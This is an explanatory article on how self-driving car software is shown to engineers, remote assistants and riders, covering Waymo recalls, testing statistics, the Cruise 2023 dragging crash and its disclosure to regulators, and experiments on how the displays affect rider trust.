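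NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a less obvious cause. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method of predicting what other road users intended. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature made it move. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the change.

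Waymo says it changed the planning priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus outweighs getting out of a vehicle's way, although the problem began with a change in prediction. Engineers found the problem by investigating why such events had become more frequent, which replaying one event could not have revealed.

The diagnosis may have been incomplete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in November 2026 because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the repair was in place. At least one later case had another cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and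 the car drove on.

Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones left the cause open. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars entered the zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Engineers need to examine the planner's priorities if the software recognised the zone and the car still drove in, but changing those priorities wouldn't help if the software missed the zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving after seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. In November it issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

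## Displays in software testing, remote assistance and incident reporting

Fixing one part of the software can cause a fault elsewhere, as happened with school buses when Waymo changed its predictions. Engineers therefore test a new version on many scenes besides the one that prompted the fix.

The tracker's developers could make it update its speed estimates for new tracks faster, so that it no longer underestimates the speed of a pedestrian coming out from behind a van. But a parked car whose box shakes by a few centimetres might then seem to be moving, and the ego vehicle might brake for it.

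### Comparing the old version with the new one

The engineers run both versions on a library of recorded and simulated scenes. A program then checks whether the car hit anything in each run and measures how close it came to other road users, how hard it braked and how long it took to get through.

Suppose the library has 10,000 scenes, and the old version fails 40 of them while the new one fails 31. To get that net gain of nine, the new version may have fixed 15 scenes and broken 6 that used to pass. The engineer most needs to see those 6, which can't be identified from the totals. The evidence of an overall improvement is also fairly weak, because if the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would still occur about 8% of the time.

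Small differences in timing can change a result even when the software is identical, so it helps to run the old version twice. If several scenes differ between those two runs, a similar number of differences between the old and new versions may be due to timing alone.

A software change may slightly alter thousands of test scenes, too many for engineers to watch. A program ranks them so that engineers see the worst first. A gap to a pedestrian that has shrunk from 2 m to 40 cm should rank far above an extra three-second wait behind a parked truck. But somebody has to choose how much weight each metric gets, and a scene in which no metric changed will never reach the top of the list. Engineers should therefore also watch some scenes picked at random.

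For each scene near the top, the engineer opens the two runs side by side on a shared clock, or draws the old car as a translucent outline over the new one. The engineer then looks for the first output that differs. If the boxes match, but the speed arrows start to differ at 0.2 seconds and the planned paths at 0.4 seconds, the change to the tracker probably caused the new behaviour.

Good results on the library can make a new version look better than it is. Developers tend to collect scenes that older versions failed, then tune the software until it passes them. Scenes that the developers haven't worked with are a fairer test.

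### Recorded road users don't react

In a replayed scene, the other road users repeat what they did when it was recorded, whatever the new software does. This can produce collisions that would not happen on the road. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 15 metres behind it are both travelling at 10 metres per second. The old version of the software drove on, but the new one brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The recorded driver doesn't brake, so the car behind reaches the ego vehicle after about 3.2 seconds. The program counts this as a collision against the new version, though an attentive driver would have slowed down.

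False passes are more dangerous. Suppose the old version edged into a junction and an oncoming driver gave way, but the new version hesitates for two seconds before turning. In the replay, the oncoming driver still gives way and the turn looks smooth. A real driver who saw the hesitation might have driven on, and the two cars could have collided.

Engineers can replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that respond to the ego vehicle, but the result depends on how the simulated drivers behave. If they always brake in time, a version of the software that cuts in too closely will pass the test. A display can at least show which road users are recorded, which are simulated, and when the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. Viewers need to check anything they see after that point before using it to judge the software.

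### How much a reviewer can conclude from watching clips

Suppose a reviewer watches 300 randomly chosen clips and finds no fault. If a share p of all clips contains a fault, the probability of drawing 300 clean ones is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The probability that every clip is clean falls to 5% when the true fault rate is about 1%, so a rate that high is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For n clean clips, the upper limit on the fault rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

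If each clip lasts 20 seconds, a fault in 1% of clips means one fault every 33 minutes of driving. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clips without a fault, or about 167 hours of viewing, and a car with that rate would still produce a fault every 56 hours.

The rule applies only to a random sample. Three hundred clips from one sunny afternoon are poor evidence about driving in rain, and clips from the top of a ranked list can't be used to estimate a rate.

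The 1% limit for 300 clean clips also holds only if the reviewer notices every fault. A team can test this by mixing in clips with known faults. If the reviewer finds 35 out of 50, the detection rate is about 70%, and the limit rises to 1.4%. This correction is rough because, with 50 test clips, the reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 81%.

Human reviewers are still useful because a metric covers only what somebody thought to define. A car may stop legally at a crossing but so close that the pedestrian steps back, or it may creep forward and make a cyclist think it is about to go. A reviewer can spot such behaviour without a definition, and engineers can then write a new metric and search the whole library for it. Metrics are better for details that people judge badly, such as whether a gap was 1.2 m or 0.9 m.

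AI models that interpret video could watch far more clips than people can. Models made mistakes about causes in Chembu and colleagues' traffic scenes, which is some reason for caution, but finding faults is a different task. Testers could measure a model's detection rate by showing it clips with known faults, as they do with human reviewers.

False alarms also add to the number of clips people must watch. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 clips contain a fault, and a model flags 80 of those along with 2% of the clean clips. People then have about 2,080 clips to watch, and only about 1 in 26 shows a fault. The model has cut the viewing by about 98% but missed 20 faults.

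### Live displays for test operators and remote assistants

A test operator has to watch the road, and at 10 metres per second the car travels 15 m during a 1.5-second glance at a screen. For someone alone in the car, a warning sound is probably safer than a full display of detections, predictions and plans, which would better suit a second employee or a later replay. A live display can still help a safety driver learn what to watch for later, as CW-Net's did with cyclists.

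Remote assistants work in a control centre and help driverless cars that can't continue by themselves. They typically join after the car has stopped and have to work out why from whatever the cameras and connection provide. Their mistakes can be serious, as when a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin.

Drawing the car's detections on the video might help a remote assistant understand why the car stopped. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment, led from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), that tested this with 114 people. Each person watched seven simulated scenes in which a car came to a safe stop, for example at a construction site or in front of a crowd of pedestrians. One group saw plain video, while the others saw detected vehicles and pedestrians marked with boxes, coloured pixels or both.

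The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 5. Complacency here means self-reported willingness to leave monitoring to the automation. The listed group sizes add up to 109, five fewer than the full sample.

| Display | People | Understanding and predictability | Trust | Complacency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain video | 25 | 3.13 | 3.23 | 2.82 |
| Boxes | 29 | 3.18 | 3.14 | 2.75 |
| Coloured pixels | 30 | 3.17 | 3.20 | 3.14 |
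| Both | 25 | 3.08 | 3.16 | 3.03 |

The displays made no significant difference to understanding or trust, or to situation awareness in any of the seven scenes. Complacency differed across the displays overall (p = 0.042), but not significantly between any two of them. Brandt and colleagues write that complacency was lowest with coloured pixels, but in their table it is highest with that display. The complacency result therefore does not justify choosing one display over another.

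With only 25 to 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in trust of a quarter of a point. The setting also made a benefit less likely to appear. The participants did not work as remote assistants and had no decisions to make. They saw only the front camera, and the simulated detector never made a mistake, so nobody could notice a pedestrian it had missed. Brandt and colleagues cite another study in which visual aids improved remote assistants' situation awareness in fog or rain. That seems a more promising use, since in clear weather an assistant can see a pedestrian without a box.

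Colouring a pedestrian's outline shows only where the software placed the person, not which parts of the image led to the detection. Brandt and colleagues expected coloured pixels to explain more than boxes because they took the colours to show which pixels the algorithm used. The "more transparent" display may therefore not have offered much more to understand than the boxes did.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

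Remote assistance was involved in the crash that led to Cruise losing its California permit for driverless cars. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had informed regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the car's recordings, partly by replaying them in Webviz. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with a California regulator.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped for a fraction of a second. It then pulled forward, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 m) and reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

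Exponent found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors relevant to collision detection detected only the woman's raised leg, and her track did not match her real position in front of the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the car was programmed to pull over after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software didn't treat that lane as a place to stop.

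After the impact, the software did not track the woman at all, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. A display of tracked objects would have been badly misleading, because it would have shown nobody under the car.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The software did not consider that possibility. An engineer watching the replay could see the two paths meet, but would need to know how the software used them to understand why the car didn't slow down.

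### What the remote assistants knew

According to Koopman, Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the woman. The car had started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, without waiting for them. A better display could at most have helped them stop the car sooner.

According to notes from Cruise's later interviews, one remote assistant said of the impact, "You could see and hear the bumps." Quinn Emanuel could not verify this, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the assistants saw. Their observations did not reach the people managing the response. Cruise first classed the crash as minor. More than six hours later, an engineer worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Koopman recommends a written log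 of what remote assistants pass on, with any injury highlighted.

### Letting the video "speak for itself"

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions. The video had no sound and showed nine camera views at once, and the dragging was visible in one of them.

At the meeting with NHTSA, the engineer presenting the video had a poor home internet connection, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants recalled that he also paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never resumed it. The meeting notes record the officials' thanks as "Video worth 1000 words," but nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

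The connection also faltered at the meeting with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). DMV officials said the footage they saw ended when the car first stopped, while several Cruise employees believed the officials had seen the full video. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably tried to play all of it, but could not confirm this from computer records.

That afternoon, Cruise played the same video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials without interruption, as many as six times. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was. Two of the four Cruise employees present had not seen the video before. One described the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning". The other noticed the movement immediately but did not recall seeing the car drag the woman.

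A clear picture apparently helped, but the city officials may also have known what to look for, since the fire department had freed the woman from under the car. A viewer who didn't know what had happened had 45 seconds to find the important movement among nine views. According to Cruise, a highway patrol official said after a later meeting that the engineer's spoken explanation was as helpful as the video.

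### What the recording could not explain

Even a perfect showing of the camera footage would not have explained why the car moved a second time, because the footage contains neither the software's mistaken detection of a side collision nor the map error. According to NHTSA's written summary of the recall that followed, the defect was that the software could make a car pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed still.

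A viewer also cannot judge by eye whether the first impact was avoidable. Cruise wrote in a January 2024 statement that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Koopman, citing Exponent's calculations, argues that the car could have stopped if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. She was then 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead, and the car was travelling at 18.4 miles per hour (8.2 metres per second). Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 5.2 metres per second squared if the brakes act at once, or 6.9 if they act 0.2 seconds later. An ordinary car can brake that hard on a dry road, so Koopman's argument looks plausible.

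The choice of what to replay can also mislead. Cruise showed reporters a 21-second clip that ended around the moment its car hit the woman. Hours after senior staff knew otherwise, it also kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Smith argues in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that at some point Cruise began misleading the public intentionally.

Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report reproduce a message in which Cruise's chief executive suggested simulating a Cruise car in the Nissan's place, because the result might be "quite powerful". The chief operating officer suspected that the simulated car would have stopped. Even an entirely accurate simulation of this kind would not help a regulator understand why the real Cruise car moved again.

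Even with the video frozen, Cruise could have supplied the missing information by saying that the car stopped, then moved forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, because its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. If Cruise was still unsure of the cause that morning, it could have described the movement and promised an explanation later.

NHTSA's rules also required Cruise to report in writing what happened before, during and after the crash, but its first two reports left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed only Cruise's side, found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District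 of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the same day as the first report, but prosecutors held that leaving the dragging out of the text made the report inaccurate and incomplete.

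## What driverless taxi companies show their riders

Riders see a much simpler version of the display that engineers use. At Waymo, the same design team works on both. In the Institute of Design's *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo* (2025), Powell, the company's head of user experience, says engineers want to see everything the car has detected and everything that affects its behaviour. They use this detail, for example, when they change how the car responds to cyclists and check the result in simulation. Powell thinks this view is far too complex for riders, who only want to get from one place to another.

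His team started by riding in ordinary cars and watching how passengers and drivers communicate. A passenger looking at a phone might feel the car slow down, glance up, see the driver watching a jogger, and go back to the phone. Waymo designed its screen to show riders what they would otherwise learn by glancing at the driver. A rider may look at the screen for only a second or two, while an engineer can pause a replay and study one pedestrian's track for ten minutes. In Google Design's *Method Podcast, Episode 14*, Powell describes "a fine line" between giving riders the right amount of information and intruding on what they are doing.

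### How Waymo redraws the street

Waymo was already limiting what it showed riders in 2017, when its test minivans had a screen on the back of each front headrest. According to Fortune (2017), the screens emphasised pedestrians and cyclists, and showed trees and buildings only about every five seconds, or every 50 m at a speed of 10 m/s.

The designers had more trouble with other vehicles. They first drew the vehicles with lidar points, much as an engineering display does. But lidar reflects only off the surfaces that face the car, so a van might appear as a back and part of one side. Riders thought these incomplete shapes meant the car couldn't see well, while the engineers protested that it could see as far as three football fields away. The designers tried to fill in the missing surfaces, but the result still looked faulty, so they replaced the points with solid shapes.

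The solid shapes hide which parts of a van the sensors have measured, but they are arguably closer to what the software has worked out, because a detector outputs a complete box, including the sides the sensors haven't measured. The half-drawn van showed the lidar data accurately but wrongly suggested that the software had detected only part of the van.

Waymo made the opposite choice for people, keeping the lidar points for pedestrians and cyclists. Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview with Powell from early 2019, explains that riders regard other people as the most important thing for the car to notice, and that they liked seeing arms and legs move in real time. Wheelchairs and crutches show up too, but a crutch could appear because the laser hit it, whether or not the software had recognised it as a crutch. The coloured underline, white for pedestrians and blue for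 cyclists, is better evidence of what the software has concluded.

The buildings on Waymo's rider screen come from Google Maps, so unlike the cyclists, they don't show what the sensors have detected. Waymo added them because riders could see buildings through the window and wondered why the screen had none, then dimmed them so they wouldn't distract from traffic and pedestrians.

Powell considers traffic cones, a small addition to the screen, one of the most worthwhile. Early riders were anxious near roadworks because they doubted that the car understood changes as recent as cones put out earlier that day. The software could already recognise cones, but the screen didn't show them. Once the screen showed them, Powell says, riders trusted the car more, and people in Waymo's user research still bring up the cones years later.

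Riders were impressed that the car recognized how the cones were arranged. But a cone on the screen shows only that the car has detected a cone, and the car still has to plan a suitable path around it. In 2026, Waymo recalled its software twice because its cars had entered construction zones or closed lanes on freeways.

### When the screen gives a reason for waiting

Waymo's 2019 and 2025 designs show riders the detected objects and the planned path, which appears as a green line on the road. Neither account of the designs mentions predicted trajectories for other road users, or explains why the screen would leave them out. Avoiding clutter is a likely reason. But without predictions, a rider in the oncoming-car scene would see the other car and a green path through the junction, with nothing to show that the taxi was braking because of that car.

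A written message can show riders why the car is behaving as it is. Waymo calls the part of the screen with these messages the status layer. In an example Waymo gave in August 2019, if the car has stopped for longer than usual, the message might be "yielding to pedestrians", while the picture shows where the pedestrians are. Other messages cover traffic signals, stop signs, railway crossings and school zones. The messages are especially useful to riders in the back seat, who may be unable to see the person the car is waiting for.

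The screen can also show the reason for the car's behavior without words. When the car is waiting to turn right and someone is on the crossing, the screen highlights that crossing. This helps with comprehension, the level of situation awareness that boxes and paths alone do little to support. If the car brakes suddenly for something the rider can't see, it also plays a sound to draw attention to the screen. Waymo uses sound sparingly because it wants riders to be free to ignore the screen most of the time.

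These accounts don't describe how the software chooses a message. Suppose the car is waiting because of a doubtful detection beyond the junction, while a pedestrian is also on the crossing. The message "Yielding to pedestrians" would be wrong, but it would seem right to everyone in the car. Autoware avoids this problem by having the planner publish the reason, but Waymo hasn't said whether its messages work the same way.

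Waymo redesigned the passenger screen again in 2021. In its April announcement, it said that riders can easily follow the trip's progress and that the screens share what the car is "thinking and seeing". It didn't mention any change to the three layers. The screen Powell described four years later still had the green path, the dimmed buildings and the status layer, so the basic design seems to have lasted.

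### The Ojai's new screens and Gemini

In July 2026, Waymo announced a new interface for the Ojai, a vehicle that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for it. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* calls the interface the first major design update in years. The cabin has three screens, and what they show depends on where people sit. Someone riding alone in the right rear seat gets the full controls on the nearest screen, while the other two may show a simpler trip summary or a media player. Waymo's older Jaguar cars don't get the update, according to Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo's Newest Robotaxi*.

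The announcement mostly covers trip information, music and cabin controls. It doesn't specify whether the standard view still includes detected objects, the green path or reasons for stopping. A new Calm Mode dims the screen and leaves only minimal trip information. Waymo said in 2019 that it always showed the simplified sensor view, but riders can apparently now hide it.

The Ojai also has a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini model. Riders can ask it to change the temperature, find a coffee shop or request that the car pull over. It can give trip information and answer general questions about Waymo, but it runs separately from the driving software and has no access to real-time driving data.

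So if a rider asks why the car has stopped, Gemini can't check what the car has detected or planned. It might correctly explain that Waymo's cars stop for school buses, but it would have no data on whether there was a bus. Riders could easily mistake this general answer for the actual reason, because the voice comes from the car. Keeping the assistant separate does have a safety advantage, because a mistake in conversation can't change how the car steers.

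### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla opened public rides in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September 2026. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), the touchscreen shows trip progress and estimated arrival time during a ride, and offers climate controls and entertainment. Riders can also press buttons to make the car pull over or to contact support. The guide's description of the ride doesn't mention detected objects, predictions or a planned path. Tesla's general page about its Robotaxi service, which also uses Model Y cars, is similarly brief about the touchscreen, saying that riders can use it to follow their trip and request support.

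The Cybercab guide doesn't mention the screen showing other road users. This is surprising, because Tesla's supervised cars have given drivers detailed views of their surroundings for years. The difference may be that a Cybercab rider has nothing to supervise. But a short guide can leave out features, so the omission is only weak evidence that the screen never shows other road users.

Tesla may have tried a more detailed display. Basenor's *Cybercab Features Revealed* (2026), a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, reports a sighting of a "special FSD visualization" in an employee's test car in early September. Public cars did not have it. The blog post's source is a single social media post, and Tesla may never release the visualization.

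Tesla has since added more camera video, which riders at first saw only at the end of the trip. *Tesla Cybercab Roundup* (Alvarez, 2026) describes side-camera feeds that help people check whether it is safe to get out. A mid-October report, 凤凰网's *坐无后视镜的特斯拉Cybercab心里发慌？* (2026), adds that the exit screen showed the left, rear and right views side by side. The Cybercab has no mirrors, and a rider had suggested making these views available throughout the trip. A Tesla interface engineer replied that the feature was in development.

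The Cybercab's live rear-camera video reached riders in Austin within two weeks, according to Victor (2026), in *Engenheiro da Tesla revela que Grok programou câmera traseira do Cybercab*. It now runs in a strip along the top of the screen, and riders can tap it to see other cameras or swipe to hide it. Tesla also added a quiet mode that darkens the whole screen, much like Waymo's Calm Mode. As of 24 October, it was unclear whether Model Y taxis would get either feature.

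The rear view lets a rider see a lorry approaching from behind, which is otherwise difficult in a car without mirrors. Waymo's drawing gives riders more evidence of what the car has detected than Tesla's video does, but less detail about the street.

### Zoox and an early service in Texas

Each Zoox rider has a screen. Zoox's *Built for riders* lists arrival time, location and route, and controls for music and air. About Amazon, the news site of Zoox's parent company, mentions the same trip information in an account of a ride. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Zoox had made the touchscreen more visible in a redesign. None of these sources mentions the screen drawing detected objects.

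A route is also different from a planned path. The line on a route map looks the same whether the car is about to brake, change lanes or drive around a parked van.

An early self-driving service in Texas showed its passengers far more. Alexander, a designer who led the work on its passenger screen, doesn't name the company in his portfolio. He inherited an engineering-style display and tried to make it less intimidating. His version had a panoramic camera view, with cars coloured blue and pedestrians and cyclists yellowish green, above a reconstruction of what the lidar detected. Passengers could switch between several viewpoints, including one behind the car, and open a map.

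Alexander kept the lidar view, which Waymo had found troublesome for showing vehicles. Placing it under the camera view may have made it easier to understand, because a passenger could match an incomplete shape to the van in the video above. The coloured video also combined the strengths of the Waymo and Tesla approaches by showing the whole street and marking what the software had identified. However, showing two pictures of the same scene made the screen busier.

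In the table, "not stated" means that the source doesn't mention the feature, which may still exist.

| Service and date | Detected objects | Predictions | Planned path | Reasons for stopping | Camera views | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo minivan, 2017 | Yes, with people emphasised | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Fortune |
| Waymo, 2019 | Yes | Not stated | Green line | Yes, in words | Not stated | Google Design |
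| Waymo, May 2025 | Yes, including cones | Not stated | Green line | Yes, in words and by highlighting crossings | Not stated | Institute of Design |
| Waymo Ojai, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Waymo |
| Tesla Cybercab, September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | When getting out | Tesla, Alvarez |
| Tesla Cybercab, October 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Throughout the ride | Victor |
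| Zoox, undated | Not stated | Not stated | Route only | Not stated | Not stated | Zoox |
| Early Texas service, undated | Yes, on video and in lidar | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Alexander |

None of these sources describes a rider's screen that shows several predicted trajectories or their probabilities. Companies have explained less about how they display predictions than about how they display detections and plans.

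### A US rear-view rule written with drivers in mind

American vehicle rules have long been written for cars with a human driver. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab car park lap isn't the real story*, reports that a rule change in July 2026 removed an obstacle to cars without steering wheels. The Cybercab has no mirrors, which raises the separate question of what its cameras have to show, and to whom.

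Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 111 covers the rear-view image. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed*, a recall notice for its ordinary cars, describes a software fault that violated the standard. The fault could delay the image by up to 11 seconds if a driver shifted into reverse soon after starting the car. Tesla advised drivers to look over their shoulder and use their mirrors in the meantime. Neither precaution makes sense in a Cybercab, which has no mirrors and no human driver to reverse it.

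NHTSA has sent Tesla 21 questions about whether the Cybercab complies with federal standards. They include whether the car has mirrors and how its rear camera meets the rules, 凤凰网 reports. By mid-October, Tesla had received another 30 days to answer. Tesla added the new camera strip while these questions were open, but riders had been asking for it since the first public rides, so the timing doesn't show that Tesla did it for the regulator.

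A requirement for a rear-view image is also a requirement for video, so a car could meet it without showing any detected objects, predicted trajectories or planned paths.

### What companies offer as evidence of trust

Waymo presents its screen as a way to build trust, and its most specific example is Powell's account of the traffic cones. He bases it on riders' comments in user research but gives no figures in his talk. Such comments help show what riders notice, but they are much weaker evidence of how much showing the cones changed riders' trust, since people who enjoy a feature may mention it even if they would have trusted the car anyway.

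Riders' experience with the cars is another possible explanation. Powell said in 2019 that people tend to trust Waymo's technology quite quickly. If trust grows over the first few rides whatever the screen shows, riders who try an old screen first and a new one later will probably report more trust with the new one. A company could avoid this by randomly assigning one of the two screens to each person on their first ride.

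Alexander reports that 98% of the people who rode in the Texas cars said they "felt safe". He only hopes that his display contributed, which is fair because there is no comparison with rides without it. The figure might have been almost as high with just a map, especially among people willing to ride in an early self-driving car.

Because so many people already feel safe, detecting an improvement would take a large experiment. If 96% of riders feel safe with a map and 98% with the full display, a company would need about 1,140 riders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A company could get a useful answer from far fewer riders by asking a question with more room for improvement, such as whether they understood why the car had just stopped.

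## How riders respond to each layer

The usual argument for showing riders what the software has computed comes from Lee and See, who advise designers to "show the process and algorithms of the automation by revealing intermediate results". In their model, as Colley and colleagues summarise it, people form beliefs about a machine from the information they have, and those beliefs shape their trust. People who trust the machine enough rely on it. Its behaviour then gives them new information, and the cycle repeats.

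A rider who feels the car brake learns something about how well it performs. If the screen marks the pedestrian who caused the braking, the rider also learns something about how the car decided to brake.

If Lee and See are right, a display should raise trust in a car that works well and lower it in one that works badly. Most experiments have measured only whether trust went up or down, and neither result alone shows whether the display succeeded.

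### Early tests of one display at a time

*Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 30 people in a parked car. A projector showed city driving on the garage wall ahead, and a small image seemed to float above the bonnet. Each person took three simulated rides of seven minutes: one with a miniature model of the street, based on Tesla's display, one with a cartoon chauffeur who looked at nearby objects, and one with only the turn indicators.

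On a scale from 0 to 4, average trust after each ride was 2.9 with the miniature street, 2.7 with the chauffeur and 2.4 with the indicators. These differences were not significant. When people rated all three displays side by side at the end, they rated the miniature street clearly higher than the other two. Haeuslschmid and colleagues think people needed to experience all three before they could compare them. But by then, people could also guess which display the researchers expected to inspire trust, so the ratings straight after each ride are more reliable evidence.

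Perceived safety differed straight after the rides, at 3.0 with the miniature street and 2.4 with the indicators. Eighteen of the 30 people said they would choose the miniature street for their own car. Others said they felt safer with no display, a preference that is easy to miss when looking only at averages.

In 2020, Colley, Bräuner and colleagues tested displays of a self-driving car's predictions about pedestrians with 15 people in virtual reality (*Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load*). In one version, symbols showed whether the car predicted that each pedestrian would cross, predicted that they would stay on the pavement, or could not predict either. A simpler version showed only whether the car had made a prediction. Each version appeared either above the pedestrians' heads, as if on the windscreen, or on a tablet in the middle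 of the dashboard.

The average trust score rose from 3.86 without a display to 5.33 with the fuller symbols on the windscreen. People ranked the simpler tablet version slightly below having no display. One participant complained that there wasn't always time to match the dots on the tablet to the people outside. Riders in driverless taxis have the same problem, because their displays are on cabin screens. The simulated car was given every pedestrian's path, so it never made a wrong prediction that might have reduced trust.

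In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) tested a display that colours detected objects. In a simulation where the colouring had no errors, 32 people gave an average trust score of 4.29 without the display and 5.17 with people, vehicles and signs coloured on the windscreen. This rise just missed statistical significance. The researchers then showed 41 other people real footage of Ulm, with colouring from a neural network that contained mistakes and flickered. Trust was 3.31 without the colours and 3.32 with them.

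This pattern fits Lee and See's argument, since a display of flawless detection should reassure riders more than one of flawed detection. But the experiments also used different people and different streets, so the flaws may not be the reason. One participant wrote that the display revealed "how bad the recognition still works" and that they had trusted the car more without it. On average, though, ratings of the car's ability to recognise objects went up.

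People who saw the colours on the real footage also felt better informed, and their self-rated situation awareness rose from 16.61 to 21.02. However, the questionnaire didn't measure whether they understood the situation correctly.

### All three layers in eight combinations

In 2022, Colley and colleagues tested all eight combinations of the three layers, from none to all three. They asked 216 people in the United States to watch a video of a drive through busy central Ulm and imagine they were in an automated car. Each person saw one combination, so about 27 people saw each one. The researchers could also compare the roughly 108 people who saw a given layer with the roughly 108 who didn't.

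The display showed detected people and cyclists in red, vehicles in blue and signs in yellow. A circle above each pedestrian showed the software's prediction: dark blue if it expected the person to cross, light blue if it expected them to stay on the pavement, and yellow if it was unsure. A row of arrows marked each of the other vehicles' predicted trajectories, and similar arrows marked the car's own planned path.

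Neural networks produced the coloured pixels and the circles, including the mistakes in them. The researchers drew all the arrows by hand in video-editing software because they knew of no method that could compute vehicle trajectories from camera video alone.

Predictions had the most effects, and nearly all of them were unfavourable.

| Average rating | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
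| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Belief that the car recognises all pedestrians (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Belief that the car recognises all vehicles (1 to 7) | 5.73 | 5.02 |
| Quality of the steering (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 5.64 |
| Agreement that the display showed too much (1 to 7) | 2.53 | 4.16 |

People who saw the predictions also gave the car's ability to predict a lower rating than people who didn't. The extra workload may have come from checking the circles. Colley and colleagues suggest that viewers had to compare their own guess about each pedestrian with the software's, which would be tiring on a crowded street.

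Everyone watched the same drive, so the lower steering rating can't reflect a difference in the driving. The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which a poor impression of one ability spreads to others. The largest effect on the car's rated abilities was the fall in belief about pedestrians, at about 0.7 standard deviations, and some of that fall may be justified. Viewers could see that some circles were wrong, and might reasonably have concluded that the car had missed any pedestrian without a circle.

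Coloured objects had little effect on their own, but they seemed to help people make sense of the planned path. People found the reasons for the car's behaviour less clear when the path appeared without the coloured objects than when there was no path, but clearer when the two appeared together. This is one of the weaker results (p = 0.023), but it makes sense, since a path alone doesn't show what the car is reacting to.

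Showing the planned path lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who saw no layers probably knew little about how such a car works, yet they rated it at least as highly as people who saw layers. Colley and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of overtrust, which would mean that the display corrected an inflated opinion of the car.

That could be true of the pedestrian circles, which showed a real network's mistakes. It is much less convincing for the planned path, because the arrows didn't come from a planner and so couldn't have revealed a planner's weaknesses.

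The paper's discussion is also more favourable to the display than its results. The researchers found higher workload with predictions and lower trust with the planned path, yet they write that they could not identify significant negative impacts of the additional information. They recommend showing all three layers, with an option to switch each one off. They also note that trust was lower than the 5.33 in the 2020 experiment, but the 2022 scale stopped at 5, so trust could not have scored that high.

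### The planned path raises trust a year later

Colley and colleagues got the opposite result for the planned path in their second 2023 experiment. They showed 238 people a drive of nearly seven minutes through a calm town, recorded from a research car with cameras, radar and lidar. Each participant saw the car's planned path, the predicted trajectories of other vehicles, both, or neither. This time, real prediction and planning software had computed the path and trajectories.

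Trust was 3.41 when the planned path was not shown and 3.71 when it was. People who saw the path also found it slightly clearer what the car would do next (5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.90 without the path).

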